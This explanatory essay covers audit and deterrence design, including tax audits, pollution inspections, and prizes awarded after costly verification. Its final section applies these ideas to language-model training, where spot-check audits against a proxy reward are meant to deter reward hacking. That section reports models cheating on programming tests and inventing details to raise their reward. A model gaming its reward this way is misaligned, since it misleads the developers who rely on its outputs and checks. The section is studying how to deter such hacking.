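If the office pays for slightly more than 200 audits in advance, everyone tells the truth and it keeps about 450. Without this commitment, it would keep 500 if it collects the penalties, but only 100 if it does not. Prepaid audits are therefore a good remedy mainly where the auditor receives little from the liars it catches.

The model predicts far more lying than there is. If the penalty equals the evaded tax, a tax office must be able to audit more than half of all returns to rule out universal lying. In the early 1980s the Internal Revenue Service audited about 2%, but Graetz and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% to 15% of taxable income went unreported. The 1984 model leaves out people who are honest by habit and those whose employers report their wages.

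A government may also set the audit budget too low on purpose. Di Porto and colleagues describe a model by Sanchez and Sobel (1993) in which the government does this because it cares about who pays the tax as well as about revenue, while the inspector wants only revenue.

### Drawing reports in public

An auditor can also let a public lottery decide which reports it checks. Before the deadline, it announces what share of each kind of report it will audit. After the deadline, it publishes a numbered list of the reports without names. The result of a lottery held on a later date then determines which numbers it has to audit. Anyone can repeat the calculation that turns the result into a selection, so the auditor can't quietly drop reports that look honest, and an official can't sell exemptions.

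The draw doesn't ensure that anyone carries out the audits, or does so carefully, so the auditor should also publish which of the selected cases it has completed. A rebate would also help, because it gives honest people who were selected but not audited a reason to complain.

Random audits can also give the auditor useful information. Under its Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, the Internal Revenue Service used to examine a random sample of returns line by line to learn which kinds were worth auditing. Honest returns contributed as much to that knowledge as false ones. An auditor that needs such information has a reason to check honest people even if it hasn't promised to, but only as many as its statistics require.

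### Paying inspectors to check

Inspectors will avoid audits if they earn nothing extra for doing them. If they earn a share of the evasion they find, they will ignore reports that look honest, including those that are honest only because people expect an audit. An auditor that wants to keep to its announced audit rate should pay inspectors for each assigned audit they complete, whatever they find.

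But an inspector paid for each check can glance at the file and move on. Kotsogiannis and Serfes (2015), in *Optimal Performance Reward, Tax Compliance and Enforcement*, study inspectors whose effort nobody can observe. In their model, the best pay depends on the evasion inspectors discover. If a lottery assigns the cases, a bonus for finding lies can encourage inspectors to look carefully without letting them choose the most lucrative files. When nearly all reports are true, inspectors will seldom earn the bonus, so the auditor may have to add some reports it knows are false.

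If inspectors do choose their own cases, the form of their bonus matters. Di Porto and colleagues calculate an example with a tax rate of 50%, a fine of 50% of the undeclared amount, enough inspectors to audit 10% of firms, and a population in which half the firms are always honest. Paying inspectors for each cheat they catch raises 3% more revenue than paying them in proportion to the evasion they find. Inspectors paid per cheat check more of the low reports, which is closer to what a committed auditor would do, while those paid by the amount concentrate on firms that report large sums.

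### What inspectors' choices cost in Italy

Di Porto and colleagues estimate this loss using INPS audits from 2000 to 2005. Italian employers owe labour taxes of about 40% of a worker's gross pay. A firm that declares too little has to pay the missing tax plus a fine of 33% of that tax. The researchers excluded audits that INPS had not chosen freely, such as those of bankrupt firms, which left 176,230 audits.

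They began by asking what the inspectors were trying to achieve. An inspector who can choose his cases will move to whichever kind of firm offers him the highest return. Firms of that kind then face more audits and cheat less, until every kind offers the same return. So if a measure of success is equal across different kinds of firm, it is probably the one inspectors are pursuing.

Among firms that declared ten workers or fewer, 40% of audits found evasion, and a firm's sector and size did little to predict whether an audit would find it. But the amount of evasion rose with firm size. This suggests that the inspectors tried to catch as many evaders as possible rather than recover the most money. The evidence doesn't fit this explanation perfectly, since audits found evasion more often in some sectors, such as transport, and 54% of audits of larger firms found it.

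The researchers then built a model of such inspectors and chose its parameters to match the share of audited firms that were honest, the average number of workers declared and the average amount hidden. For the smallest firms, the model implies that 62% are honest and that the others declare 83% of their workforce.

INPS audits only about 2% of small firms a year. With a 33% fine, that is far too few to explain how little these firms cheat. The model therefore assumes that small firms act as if discovery cost them nearly seven times the amount they hide. With a penalty that large, an audit rate of 5.5% deters them. The researchers compared the inspectors' own choices with a committed rule that uses the same number of audits. Under this rule, inspectors audit 5.5% of the firms that report below a threshold and none of the others. The researchers made the same comparison for larger firms. The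 table gives revenue per dishonest firm in units of one worker's average pay.

| Workers declared | Honest firms | Revenue per dishonest firm, inspectors choose | Revenue per dishonest firm, committed rule | Gain in revenue from all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 62% | 1.32 | 1.47 | 3.9% |
| 11–25 | 50% | 6.55 | 6.80 | 1.8% |
| 26–50 | 47% | 15.26 | 15.78 | 1.8% |

Di Porto and colleagues put the gain at about 5%, but their detailed figures imply the 2% to 4% in the last column. The gain is so small partly because, according to the model, INPS already collects at least 94% of what it would receive if every firm were honest.

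The estimate depends heavily on how much firms are assumed to fear discovery, which the researchers inferred from firms' behaviour and did not measure. It also covers only simple threshold rules, so a more refined rule might gain more. Most importantly, it holds the number of audits fixed, so it measures what INPS loses because inspectors check the wrong firms, not what an auditor would lose if it could save money by cancelling audits. The example in which the office receives no penalties shows that the second loss can be much larger.

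### How an outsider can check the auditor

The simplest way to test whether an office audits as often as it promised is to compare the number of completed audits with the number of reports, separately for each kind of report. An overall rate can hide a broken promise about the low reports. In the tax example without commitment, the office audits 100 of 1,000 returns, or 10% overall, but it checks 20% of the low reports and none of the high ones.

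If the auditor publishes no figures, or an outsider doesn't trust them, the outsider can ask reporters whether they have been audited. Suppose the auditor has promised to check 20% of low reports, chosen at random. If the outsider asks 14 randomly chosen people who made low reports and none has been audited, the promise is probably false, because this would happen less than 5% of the time if the auditor were keeping it. Detecting a partial breach takes a larger sample. With 100 people, the outsider could accuse the auditor if 12 or fewer had been audited. He would then wrongly accuse an auditor who checks 20% about one time in forty, and would catch one who checks only 10% about four times in five.

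Low audit rates are much harder to verify. If the promised rate is 1%, the outsider has to find 299 people who weren't audited to be as confident as he was with 14. This is another drawback of combining rare audits with large penalties, since reporters who can't tell whether the auditor is keeping its promise have less reason to believe it.

With the authorities' permission, the outsider can test how thorough the audits are by submitting reports that contain known errors. The share of these that the auditor exposes depends on both how many reports it audits and how often its audits catch errors. If the auditor claims to check 20% of reports but exposes only 12% of the planted ones, it is either doing fewer audits than it says or missing two in five of the errors in the reports it checks.

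If a committed audit rule deters everyone, audits should find almost no deliberate lies. If they regularly find many, people may not believe the announced rate, or the rate may be too low. Di Porto and colleagues' test helps to show whether inspectors are following the rule, using only the audit records. If inspectors catch cheats equally often among every kind of report they check, they are probably choosing cases to maximise their own return rather than following the rule.

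## Deterring lies when each single penalty is small

If the penalty cannot exceed what a lie would gain, the auditor has to check at least half of all reports to deter lying. The auditor has no alternative when a reporter files only once. But many reporters file every month or every year, and others want something the auditor controls. The auditor can then threaten liars with closer audits in future, or refuse them what they asked for.

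### Stricter audits for those who were caught

American firms mostly obeyed pollution rules in the 1980s even though regulators seldom inspected them and fined them little. Harrington (1988) offered an explanation in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*. In his model, the regulator divides firms into a lenient group and a strict group. A firm caught cheating in the lenient group moves to the strict one, and a firm found honest in the strict group has a chance of moving back.

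Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model with the following inspection rates and fines.

| Group | Chance of inspection | Fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20% | 50 | 10 |
| Strict | 50% | 300 | 150 |

Suppose a factory saves 200 a month by switching off its filters and reporting that they ran, and keeps that saving even if an inspector catches it. The expected fine in either group is too small to deter this. But if the factory is in the strict group and an inspection finds it honest, it has a 90% chance of returning to the lenient group. An honest factory therefore has a 45% chance of returning each month, compared with zero if it cheats.

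A factory that always cheats pays 140 less a month in the lenient group than in the strict one. It has an 80% chance of still being in the lenient group a month later. If δ is what a unit of money next month is worth to the factory today, a return is worth

140/(1 − 0.8δ).

With δ at 0.9, this is 500. A 45% chance of it next month is worth 0.45 × 0.9 × 500 = 202.5 today. Honesty costs the factory 200 and cheating costs it 150 on average, so the chance of returning easily outweighs the 50 it would save by cheating.

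| Value today of 1 next month (δ) | Value of the chance to return | Largest saving that honesty in the strict group can outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 150 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 175 |
| 0.5 | 52.5 | 202.5 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 250 |
| 0.9 | 202.5 | 352.5 |

The factory in the example is honest in the strict group if δ is at least 0.49. A factory that may close or leave the scheme has a lower δ. If each month has a 10% chance of being the last, δ is 0.9 even for an owner who values next year's money as highly as today's.

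The threat deters cheating only in the strict group. A factory in the lenient group still cheats, because it saves 200 and expects to pay 10. Over time, it spends 69% of its months in the lenient group and is honest in the other 31%.

The regulator cannot fix this by making the strict group harsher. Friesen (2001) shows in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* that using two groups has no advantage if the regulator wants every factory to comply all the time. A factory that is honest in both groups pays the same 200 in each, so it is no worse off in the strict one. Only the lenient group's own fine can then deter it from cheating there.

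Dividing factories into a strict and a lenient group does save inspections if the regulator will accept partial honesty. Friesen improves on Harrington's design by moving factories into the strict group at random and never inspecting the lenient group. The table compares three ways of keeping half the factories honest at any time, with no fine in the lenient group, a fine of 300 in the strict group and δ at 0.9.

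| Scheme | Inspections per 100 factories a month |
|---|---|
| Permanently inspect one half of the factories often enough to deter them | 33 |
| Harrington's two groups, with the best inspection rates | 27.5 |
| Friesen's two groups | 19 |

Under Friesen's rule, the regulator each month moves 38% of the lenient group, chosen at random, into the strict group. It inspects 38% of the strict group and releases the factories it finds honest. The rule cannot achieve very high rates of honesty, and it fails if honesty costs too much relative to the fine. All these calculations assume that the regulator knows what honesty costs each factory. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, finds that Harrington's result may not hold if the regulator does not know these costs.

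### A third group that nobody should enter

*Avoiding tax avoidance* (Greenberg, 1984) showed that a tax office with a fixed audit budget can reduce evasion to any level it chooses by adding a third group of taxpayers. The office audits everyone in this group every time and never releases them. The first group is small and faces a moderate audit rate, while the second is large and faces a low one. A taxpayer caught in the first group moves to the second, and one caught in the second moves to the third. A taxpayer in the second group who is audited and found truthful returns to the first.

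Suppose a lie gains 1, and an audit takes back a liar's gain and imposes a penalty of 1. If the office audits 20% of the first group, a lie there gains 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so everyone in it lies until caught. People in the second group who lie risk permanent confinement to the third, where lying is never profitable. Honesty eventually returns them to the first group, where they can again lie at a profit. People in the second group are therefore honest if they are patient enough. Because the office seldom audits them, they stay there for a long time.

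| Audit rate in the second group | Share of people who lie | Audits per 1,000 reports | Largest discount on next period's money at which this works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 133 | 2.9% |
| 5% | 20% | 80 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 19 | 0.03% |

The scheme in the last row needs far fewer audits than the 476 that an auditor who ignored the record would need to deter the same 95% of reporters. But it requires reporters to discount the future by only 0.03% between reports, which is unrealistically low for people who file one tax return a year. For people who report daily, the same rate amounts to about 10% a year, which is believable, so the scheme could suit them.

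### Whether people respond to the threat

Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students at Purdue University play the two-group game. Each round had a 90% chance of being followed by another under the same rules, which corresponds to a δ of 0.9. The table shows how often students in the strict group cheated.

| Saving from cheating | Cheated with a 10% chance of return | Cheated with a 90% chance of return | Prediction |
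|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 18% | Nobody cheats in either case |
| 200 | 49% | 37% | All cheat at 10%, nobody at 90% |
| 375 | 81% | 64% | All cheat in both cases |

A better chance of return reduced cheating at every level, even where the theory predicts no effect. But cheating fell by only twelve percentage points in the middle row, where the theory predicts a fall of a hundred. Cason and Gangadharan explain this by assuming that people choose the more profitable option more often, but not always, and make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Dislike of risk did not help explain the results.

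Harrington's cheapest scheme makes honesty only slightly more profitable than cheating for those in the strict group, so it needs a safety margin, as a single fine does.

There is less field evidence. Cason and Gangadharan cite two studies. In Helland's 1998 study, American pulp and paper mills caught in a violation were inspected more often for the next one or two quarters. In Eckert's 2004 study of Canadian petroleum storage sites, inspections slightly deterred later violations. These results fit Harrington's model but do not prove that it explains why firms comply. *Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation, in which the regulator tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere.

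### Old reports and audit cycles

An auditor who discovers a lie can also reopen the person's earlier reports. Cason and Gangadharan describe an experiment by Alm and colleagues (1993) in which a discovered lie guaranteed audits of either the person's next reports or his previous ones. Audits of previous reports produced more honesty. A liar who faces future audits can avoid further penalties by telling the truth for a while, but he can't change what he has already filed.

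Auditing old reports could greatly strengthen the deterrent effect of a weak penalty. If every audit also covers the three previous reports, each report has four chances of being checked. An audit rate of 20% then gives a lie a 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, chance of being exposed. When the gain and the penalty are both 1, deterring a patient reporter requires a 50% chance, so the 20% rate is enough with the old reports but not without them. The method needs evidence that lasts, such as bank records, so it would not suit chimney emissions, which an auditor cannot measure years later.

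Ravikumar and Zhang propose audit cycles for taxpayers who may hide a rise in income. A taxpayer's record affects how the tax authority treats him even when it has caught nobody lying. The authority promises not to audit him until he has reported a low income for a certain length of time, and then audits him at random. If the audit confirms his report, he gets a reward and a new audit-free period begins.

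During the audit-free period, the authority deters lies by steadily reducing the consumption of people who report a low income, so someone who hides a high income gives up more the longer he waits. In unemployment insurance, this would mean a benefit that shrinks every month. But the decline also hurts people who really are out of work, and the harm grows with time while the cost of an audit stays the same. Eventually an audit becomes worth its cost, and the authority can restore the benefit of those who pass. Audits are less frequent when they cost more. If an auditor copied the audit-free period without the falling payments, people would know when they could lie safely.

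### Checking a claim before awarding the prize

Many auditors cannot impose fines but can decide who gets a grant, a job or a hospital. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) consider an organisation with one prize to award and several applicants, all of whom want it. Each applicant knows how much the organisation would gain by choosing them. The organisation can verify a claim at a cost before it decides, and an applicant caught lying gets nothing.

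An applicant has no reason to lie if his chance of winning with the truth is at least as high as his chance of winning unchecked with any false claim. The organisation could ensure this by always checking the highest claim and awarding the prize if it is true. But when all the claims are low, the check may cost more than it is worth.

Under the best rule, the organisation chooses a *favoured* applicant in advance. It subtracts the cost of a check from each of the other applicants' claims. If none of these reduced claims exceeds a threshold, the favoured applicant gets the prize without a check. Otherwise the organisation checks the applicant with the highest claim after costs, who may be the favoured one, and gives him the prize if his claim is true. Nobody can gain by lying, because an applicant's own claim can never win him the prize without a check.

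For example, suppose two projects are each worth between 0 and 100 to a foundation, with all values equally likely, and a check costs c. If the applicant who is not favoured claims a value of s, the foundation can fund the favoured applicant without a check and expect 50, or it can check the better project, fund it and expect 50 + s²/200 − c. The two options are equally good when s² = 200c.

| Cost of a check | Claim by the other applicant that triggers a check | Awards that follow a check | Awards that go to the weaker project |
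|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 80% | 2% |
| 8 | 40 | 60% | 8% |
| 18 | 60 | 40% | 18% |
| 32 | 80 | 20% | 32% |
| 50 | 100 | 0 | 50% |

Expensive checks therefore make the awards worse but do not lead applicants to lie. The favoured applicant should be someone who is costly to check, whose projects are usually good, or whose value is relatively certain. If the applicants are alike in these respects, the foundation can choose the favoured one by lot.

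### Taking back only part of the prize

In Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's model, checks are free but come only after the award, and the penalty is limited. Suppose a foundation pays a research grant in instalments and can cancel the remaining ones if it discovers a lie. If s is the share it can cancel, a liar who wins keeps 1 − s of the grant. To keep everyone honest, the foundation must give even the weakest applicant at least 1 − s times the strongest applicant's chance of winning.

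With many applicants, the best rule is a shortlist. The foundation includes everyone whose claim is above a threshold and a random fraction, 1 − s, of those below it, then draws the winner by lot from the shortlist. The table shows the result when projects are again worth between 0 and 100.

| Share of the grant the foundation can cancel | Weak applicants' chance of winning relative to strong ones' | Grants that go to projects below the threshold | Average value of the winning project |
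|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 24% | 76 |
| 75% | 25% | 33% | 67 |
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 59 |
| 25% | 75% | 46% | 54 |
| 0 | 100% | Pure lottery | 50 |

Attracting more applicants doesn't improve these averages. The best of a hundred projects would be worth about 99, but the foundation can't always choose it, because weak applicants would then have no chance of winning honestly and would lie. The foundation would do better to pay more of the grant at the end. If it delays payment so that it can cancel 90% of the grant instead of 50%, the average value of the chosen project rises from 59 to 76.

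If there are few applicants and the penalty is large enough, the highest claim wins, but the foundation limits the range of claims. With two applicants and a penalty of 75%, it treats every claim below 44 as 44 and every claim above 78 as 78, and settles ties by lot. The winning project is then worth 65 on average, slightly less than the 67 the foundation would get by always choosing the better project.

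A costly check before the award can be better than a free one afterwards. With two applicants and a penalty of 50%, free checks after the award produce an average value of at most 59. Checking beforehand at a cost of 8 leaves 61 after paying for the checks.

According to Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, Li (2020) extended this work to checks that cost money after the award and to applicants who differ in ways the auditor knows. The auditor can then save on checks by giving weak applicants better odds. If they win ρ times as often as strong ones, the auditor has to check a strong winner with a probability of at least

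p = (1 − ρ)/s.

With a penalty of 75%, raising ρ from a quarter to a half means that only two in three strong winners must be checked, instead of all of them. It also lowers the average value of the winning project, before subtracting the cost of checks, from 67 to 59.

### When the auditor has a fixed number of checks

An auditor with a fixed staff cannot carry out extra checks when a promising claim arrives. Brzustowski and Erlanson apply their model of this problem to emission permits, which a regulator can issue in any quantity. Every firm wants as many permits as possible, but the regulator wants to give each firm only what it needs.

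Under the best rule, a firm that asks for no more than a basic allowance receives that allowance without an audit, even if it needs less. The regulator chooses which firms to audit from those that ask for more. Among these, an audited firm gets all it asked for if it told the truth and nothing if it lied, while an unaudited firm gets less than it asked for. An honest firm in this group is therefore better off if it is audited, as it would be with a rebate.

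A firm that lies receives z if it is not audited and nothing if it is caught. To make the lie worth no more than the basic allowance, b, the regulator needs an audit probability of 1 − b/z. If b is 16 and z is 32, for example, the probability is 50%. The regulator can therefore make up for a shortage of auditors by giving unaudited firms less. With very many firms, a fixed staff works as well as audits bought one at a time, because the number of large requests becomes predictable.

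*Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2024) studies how an office should allocate identical prizes, such as work permits, when it can make fewer checks than it has prizes. The best rule awards some permits on merit and the rest by lottery. The lottery gives weak applicants a reason to be honest, because they can still win if they admit that they are weak but get nothing if they lie and are checked.

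Suppose 3,000 people apply for 1,600 permits and the office can check 700. It gives permits to the 1,000 strongest applicants and checks 700 of them, so a liar among them has a 30% chance of escaping. The other 600 permits go by lottery to the remaining 2,000 people, who also have a 30% chance of getting one. If the office could make only 500 checks, it would have to award only about 790 permits on merit, and the rest by lottery, to keep the two chances equal.

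With fewer people, the number of strong applicants is hard to predict, and the rule needs two cutoffs. If there are few strong applicants, the office can check them all, so a fairly low cutoff is safe. Once there are more than it can check, the additional permits go only to applicants above a higher cutoff.

Under this rule, honesty is best only for someone who doesn't know how many strong rivals he has. If he learned that they would take every permit, the lottery would be worthless to him and he would lie. The office should therefore keep the claims secret until the deadline. The favoured-applicant rule doesn't need this secrecy, because under that rule nobody can gain by lying, whatever the others claim.

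### Exclusion as the penalty

Dai and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their auditor awards a prize in every round and cannot take it back or impose a fine, but can exclude a liar from all later rounds. The auditor also starts without knowing how much each participant tends to value the prize.

Imagine four research teams that share a microscope. For each time slot, every team reports how useful the microscope would be, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the team with the highest report gets it. Afterwards, the institute may audit the winner. If it audits with a fixed probability p, a team will be honest as long as p times the value of its future slots is at least 1, the most it could gain from a lie. At a rate of 1%, that means future slots worth at least 100 in total. Teams that expect less may lie, but the loss they cause is limited. With K teams, the value lost over all rounds is at most

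K(K − 1)/p.

A fixed rate checks some teams too often at the start, when they have much to lose, and too rarely near the end. The adaptive scheme instead raises the audit rate as a team's future shrinks. If T − t slots remain, q is the estimated share of slots that the team wins, and c is the least that a winning slot can be worth, the audit probability is

4(1 + K²)/[(T − t)qc],

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. The value lost is then at most K², however many slots there are. The number of audits grows at most in proportion to K³ log T/c, so it rises very slowly with the length of the scheme.

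The table applies both rules to the four teams, assuming they win equally often and that every winning slot is worth at least 0.5. The adaptive figures exclude the early slots, in which the institute audits every winner until it has an estimate of q.

| Rule | Most value that can be lost | Audits in 10,000 slots | Audits in 1,000,000 slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate of 1% | 1,200 | 100 | 10,000 |
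| Fixed rate of 75% | 16 | 7,500 | 750,000 |
| Adaptive rate | 16 | about 2,100 | about 4,600 |

A team could try to distort the estimates of q through its reports. The institute therefore publishes each estimate and asks all the teams whether it is biased. If any team objects, the institute keeps measuring. Dai and colleagues prove that honest objections are in the teams' interest.

The adaptive scheme has a weaker guarantee than the fixed rate. The fixed rate's limit holds in every equilibrium, but the adaptive scheme is only guaranteed to have at least one equilibrium that meets its limits. Dai and colleagues don't rule out other equilibria in which the teams behave worse.

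Exclusion also deters less as the end approaches. In the example, the institute audits every winner in the last 544 slots, so a scheme with fewer slots than that would save no audits. In the final slot, even a certain audit deters nobody, because the liar has no future slots to lose. An auditor can reduce this problem by not fixing the end in advance, so that there is always some chance of another round.

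### New names and mistaken records

Threats based on a record fail if a reporter can easily start again under another name. In Harrington's example, being in the strict group instead of the lenient one costs a factory 277 over time when δ is 0.9. If new firms start in the lenient group, the owner of a factory in the strict group would pay up to that amount to close it and reopen as a new company. The regulator can remove this temptation by putting all newcomers in the strict group, but this means more inspections for honest ones. Dai and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a fixed set of participants. Where people can come and go, an excluded liar can return under a new name, unless newcomers have to wait or leave a deposit and lose as much by doing so as they would from exclusion.

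Mistaken audits do more damage when their results stay on the record. Harford (1991), in *Measurement error and state-dependent pollution control enforcement*, considers a two-group scheme in which errors affect both the fines and the moves between groups. An honest firm can return to its original group under this scheme, whereas no one can leave Greenberg's third group. Cason and Gangadharan point out that everyone eventually ends up in that third group if auditors sometimes accuse honest people.

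How soon this happens depends on the number of reports. The version of Greenberg's scheme with a 1% audit rate in the second group is believable only if people report roughly daily. If 5% of audits wrongly accuse an honest person and people otherwise behave as before, half of them will be in the third group after about four years. The auditor would then need more than 500 audits per 1,000 reports instead of 19.

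Such errors do less harm in Ravikumar and Zhang's scheme. If an audit wrongly labels a taxpayer as rich, he receives a penalty but may still be randomly audited later, and that audit can clear him. Dai and colleagues extend their scheme to audits that contain random errors or that the winner can partly distort. An auditor should also have a second auditor confirm the finding before excluding anyone permanently.

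## Spot checks in the training of language models

The schemes so far assume a reporter who knows the audit rule and chooses his reports to suit it. Developers of language models also can't audit everything, but the reporter in their case is a model that learns by trial and error. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes many responses, a scoring program rates them, and each update makes highly rated responses more likely. Because the program has to rate every response, it can use only limited computation on each, so it often rewards responses that only look good.

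The *proxy reward* is a score that takes little computation. The *gold reward* is a more trusted score that takes too much computation to use every time, such as the result of a full set of tests or the verdict of a larger model. The model being trained is the reporter, and its response is the report. An audit replaces the proxy reward with the gold reward, and the penalty is an amount subtracted from the result.

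The same deterrence condition applies in training. If a coding model gets 1 more unit of reward for claiming that its program works than for admitting that it doesn't, and an audit takes back that unit and subtracts another 4, the developer has to audit one claim in five to deter false claims.

### What a model in training responds to

A model can respond to this arithmetic without calculating anything or thinking about rewards. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's theory to language models, but it treats a model as having an incentive to do something only when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely.

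Becker's equivalence has a counterpart in training. In a common method, the model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the update weights each one by its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under this method, audits affect the average update only through the audit probability p multiplied by the total deduction g + L. The average update therefore depends on the expected deduction, as a risk-neutral reporter's choice would. For example, auditing half the responses and deducting 2 has the same average effect as auditing one in twenty and deducting 20.

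The average can be a poor guide to a single training run, however. A penalty deters a calculating reporter even if it is never imposed, but a model learns only from penalties it receives. Suppose a model lies in one response out of a thousand, each update uses 512 responses, and the developer audits 2% of them. Over 600 updates, the model tells about 307 lies and the audits catch about six. The other 301 earn the higher reward. A large enough penalty makes up for this on average, but the result depends heavily on when the six lies are caught and what else those responses contain.

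Announcing an audit rate also has no effect on a model unless the announcement appears in its prompt. The developer therefore doesn't need to make the threat believable, but still has to carry out the audits. If the developer stops auditing because the lies have disappeared, training will reinforce the next lie the model happens to tell.

The developer also cannot replace audits with a closer look at the proxy rewards, because each audit supplies information that the training record lacks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) considers a program that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The training record would be exactly the same if all the answers the program accepted were correct. A monitor with access only to this record therefore cannot tell the two cases apart, and a correction based on it cannot be guaranteed to reduce wrong answers without also reducing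 right ones.

The proxy reward can therefore rise while the model gets worse. If the program accepts 60% of answers and 10% of those are wrong, 54% of all answers are correct. If it later accepts 70% and 30% of those are wrong, only 49% are correct. Moya and colleagues show that the problem can reinforce itself, because wrong answers contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted ones. A developer that waits until wrong answers are common therefore has to counteract a stronger pressure towards them.

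### Why a larger fine may not be a larger penalty

A developer can set any penalty for a caught lie, but some training programs limit its effect by clipping rewards to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, and an honest answer earns 0.5 while an uncaught lie earns 1, then lying gains 0.5 over honesty when it is missed and loses at most 1.5 when it is caught. To deter lying, the developer has to audit at least 0.5/(0.5 + 1.5), or 25%, of the responses, even if the nominal penalty is 1,000.

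Other programs *normalise* rewards by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. A huge fine also increases the standard deviation, so most of its effect cancels out. Li and colleagues show that no advantage in a group of K responses can fall below −(K − 1)/√K, which is −2.47 for eight responses and −3.75 for sixteen. When one fine in a group of eight is far larger than every other difference in reward, the other seven responses each get an advantage of about 0.35, including any that contain the same lie but were not caught.

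Normalising rewards within a group of responses can set a high minimum for the audit rate. Suppose one response out of sixteen passes a test by cheating and the other fifteen fail. If nobody catches the cheating, the response's advantage is 3.75. If an audit catches it, the advantage can't fall below −3.75, however much reward the developer deducts. The largest possible penalty equals the gain, so the developer has to audit more than half of such responses to discourage cheating.

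This helps explain what Li and colleagues found when they trained a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on programming problems. Passing a quick test earned a reward of 3.5, failing it earned 0.5, and an audit that exposed a cheat changed the reward to −2.5. Relative to failing the test, the gain from an undetected cheat and the penalty for an exposed one were therefore both 3. At the start, 24% of responses were cheats. The researchers could audit a third of the responses that passed, well below the half that the deterrence condition requires.

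| Which passing responses the researchers audited | Cheating late in training |
|---|---|
| Single responses chosen at random | 46% to 56% |
| Whole groups chosen at random | 36% to 52% |
| Whole groups, starting with those in which the fewest responses passed | Near zero |

The last method used about half as many audits as choosing groups at random. It works because it checks every passing response in some groups, so cheating there is sure to fail, and it starts with the groups where an uncaught cheat would gain most. In a group of sixteen, a lone cheat has an advantage of 3.75, compared with only 0.97 for each of eight cheats.

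Audits that only took back the gain were much less effective. When a caught cheat earned the same 0.5 as an ordinary failure, checking the groups with the fewest passes worked no better than checking random groups, and cheating spread to groups with more passes. This fits the theory, since the penalty was zero.

### Frequent mild audits against rare severe ones

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested Becker's equivalence more directly, using models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They used the economic term *rent* for the part of a response's proxy reward that the gold reward does not support. The proxy reward came from a small reward model, a program trained to predict which of two responses is better, and the gold reward was the average of the scores from two larger ones. They standardized all scores, so one unit is one standard deviation.

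Without audits, training raised the proxy reward steadily while the gold reward levelled off. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward was rent, and some of that came from fabrication. The researchers tested the models with questions on 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that do not exist. Before training, the models invented details in 83% to 95% of their answers. After training with a proxy that rewarded confident detail, they did so in 97% to 100%. Training with another proxy, which preferred answers that looked diligent, reduced fabrication to between 17% and 30%, but those models also stopped answering most ordinary factual questions.

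For the audit experiment, the researchers used the first proxy and a model from the same family. They write z_p for the proxy reward, z_g for the gold reward and ρ = z_p − z_g for the rent. A response that escapes an audit earns z_p. An audited one earns

R = z_g − F × max(0, ρ − τ).

An audit therefore takes back all the rent and adds a fine of F for each unit of rent above a tolerance τ. The researchers set τ so that a tenth of the responses exceeded it before training. In the main comparison, they kept pF at 1 and ran each combination three times, for 600 updates of 512 responses each. Two judge models then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts before and after this training.

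| Audit rate | Fine F | Responses audited | Win rate over the starting model | Rent as a share of the gain in proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 6,100 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 15,400 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 61,400 | 71.4% | 11% |
| 5% | 0 | 15,400 | 68.0% | 37% |
| 100% | 0 | 307,200 | 75.7% | −26% |

The negative figure in the last row means that the gold reward rose more than the proxy reward.

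Across the three rows with pF = 1, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5 points). Wang and colleagues conclude that frequent mild audits work better than rare severe ones. Friesen found the opposite among students, who responded more to large fines than to frequent inspections.

Almost all the improvement in win rate came as the audit rate rose from 2% to 5% of responses. Going from 5% to 20% took four times as many audits and raised the win rate by only half a point, less than the usual variation between runs. The experiment therefore supports auditing 5% of responses instead of 2%, but gives little reason to audit 20%.

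### Did certainty cause the improvement?

Keeping pF constant does not keep the deterrent constant, because an audit also removes the rent. Above the tolerance, an extra unit of rent is worth (1 − p) − pF on average, which is −p when pF = 1. The average loss per extra unit is therefore 0.02 at the lowest audit rate and 0.20 at the highest. The total expected deduction, p(1 + F), rises from 1.02 to 1.20. Keeping it at 1.20 would have required fines of 59, 23 and 5 instead of 50, 20 and 5.

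A higher audit rate also puts more gold reward into training, which could improve a model even if it deterred nothing. Wang and colleagues checked this by auditing 5% of responses without a fine. The win rate was 1.4 points higher than with no audits, and 4.3 points higher when they added the fine. They take this as a sign that deterrence produced most of the improvement.

That check is weak evidence about the 20% rate, at which the model receives four times as much gold reward as at 5%. Without fines, the win rate was 68.0% at an audit rate of 5% and 75.7% at 100%. A straight line between these points gives 69.2% at an audit rate of 20%. If equal percentage increases in the audit rate have equal effects, the estimate is 71.6%. With fines, the win rate at 20% was 71.4%, so the gold reward alone could account for about half of the improvement over no audits by the first estimate, or all of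 it by the second. Running the audits without fines at 2% and 20% would settle the question.

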